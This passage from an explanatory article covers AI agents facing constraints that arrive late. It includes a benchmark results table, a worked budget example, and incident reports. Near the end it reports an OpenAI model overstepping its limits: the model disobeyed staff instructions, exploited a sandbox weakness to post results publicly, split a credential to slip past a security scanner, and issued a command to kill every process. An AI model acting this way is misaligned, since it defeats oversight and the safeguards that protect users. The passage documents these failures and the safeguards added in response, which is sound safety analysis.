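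The agent proposes a plan for a task such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Language model judges check the plan against the hidden list of constraints, and a simulated user tells the agent which ones it violated. The agent then revises the plan. The exchange ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when it goes two consecutive turns without violating a new constraint and still has no valid plan. To succeed, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

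| Model | Final plan satisfies all constraints | Final plan also meets the quality standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

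Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest share of plans that satisfied the constraints, but only about four in ten of those plans were good enough to count as successes. A plan that does very little can avoid every prohibited tool and still fail to remove the wrinkles from the suit. Safety Gym's four-legged robot similarly met its cost limit by doing very little.

Liu and colleagues then gave four models, at every turn, an updated written list of all the constraints disclosed so far. The share of plans that satisfied the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. So the models had lost track of some constraints, but their main difficulty was finding a good plan that satisfied the constraints they knew about. SCARBench's agents gained more from a reminder because their tasks were still easy when they followed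 the rule, such as making a backup before deleting a file.

By contrast, when the judges told the models which quality standards their plans had missed, success rates rose by about 10 points over several revisions, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models apparently fixed the quality problems pointed out to them but broke constraints that their earlier plans had satisfied.

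The benchmark rewards agents for learning constraints by proposing plans that violate them, which would be dangerous outside a test. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini had the highest success rates and also ran into the most constraints, more than four per turn on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models proposed more varied plans after each rejection. This is harmless as long as the agent only describes its plans, but an agent that carried out each plan before hearing the objections would learn that high heat was banned only after scorching the suit.

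### A limit that arrives too late

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip and has spent 120 when the user announces that the whole trip may cost at most 100. The remaining budget is $100-120=-20$. If the agent can't get any money back, it can't meet the limit, even by spending nothing more. If the user had stated the limit when the agent had spent 80, the agent could have continued with any plan that cost no more than the remaining 20.

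In general, let $C$ be the amount already spent, $d$ the newly announced limit and $m(s)$ the lowest further cost that is possible from the current state $s$. The agent can still comply only if

$$C+m(s)\le d.$$

An agent that learns the limit after spending 80 may therefore be too late to stay within it. If the agent has also signed a rental agreement with 30 still to pay, $m(s)$ is at least 30 and the total will be at least 110. Opening the water tank's valve is the same kind of commitment.

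Better planning or more training can't help, because any new plan has to start from a state that includes the earlier payments. The same is true of rules about order. If the user asks for a backup after the agent has permanently deleted the only copy of a file, the agent can't make one, however well it remembers the request.

A CMDP also gives no guidance about what to do next, because once the agent has spent 120, stopping immediately and spending another 1,000 are both infeasible. A Lagrange multiplier would favor smaller overruns, but it would keep rising until avoiding further spending outweighed everything else. That is sensible if the agent can stop, but not if stopping leaves the traveler stranded halfway.

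A refund counts as a negative cost. If the agent has spent 120 and can cancel a booking to recover 20, the final total is 100, which meets the limit. It would still violate an anytime constraint that applied from the start, because the running total had already reached 120. The user may not have made clear which constraint they meant, or whether "spend at most 100" covers the whole trip or only purchases from now on, so the agent should ask before it cancels anything.

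An agent can prepare for late constraints by asking about limits before its first irreversible step or by keeping its choices reversible. Suppose a refundable booking costs 6 more than a nonrefundable one, and there is a 10 percent chance that the user will later announce a limit the booking breaks. The refundable booking is worth the extra 6 if breaking that limit would do more than 60 in harm. The agent has to estimate the probability and the harm, but it doesn't need to know exactly which constraint will come.

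### Incidents with deployed agents

Shen and colleagues cite press reports of accidents outside the laboratory that they describe as related to the failures in SCARBench. In one, a security researcher at Meta said an agent had run amok in her inbox. In another, a coding service deleted a user's production database. The reports alone don't establish that distance from an earlier instruction caused either accident.

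OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a clearer conflict between instructions. The company was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted its result publicly.

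OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cited it.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the language model after detecting an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed it whole. A check that examined actions one at a time could accept each step. The water tank's shield avoids this problem by using a model of the tank, but nobody has such a model for everything an agent can do on a computer.

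OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and reports that training for this kept the model aligned for longer. When OpenAI repeated a small set of earlier tasks under the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones the monitor missed to be low in severity. OpenAI does not give the numbers, and it was assessing its own system. It restored limited access and wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

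One of the actions OpenAI classified as low severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran.
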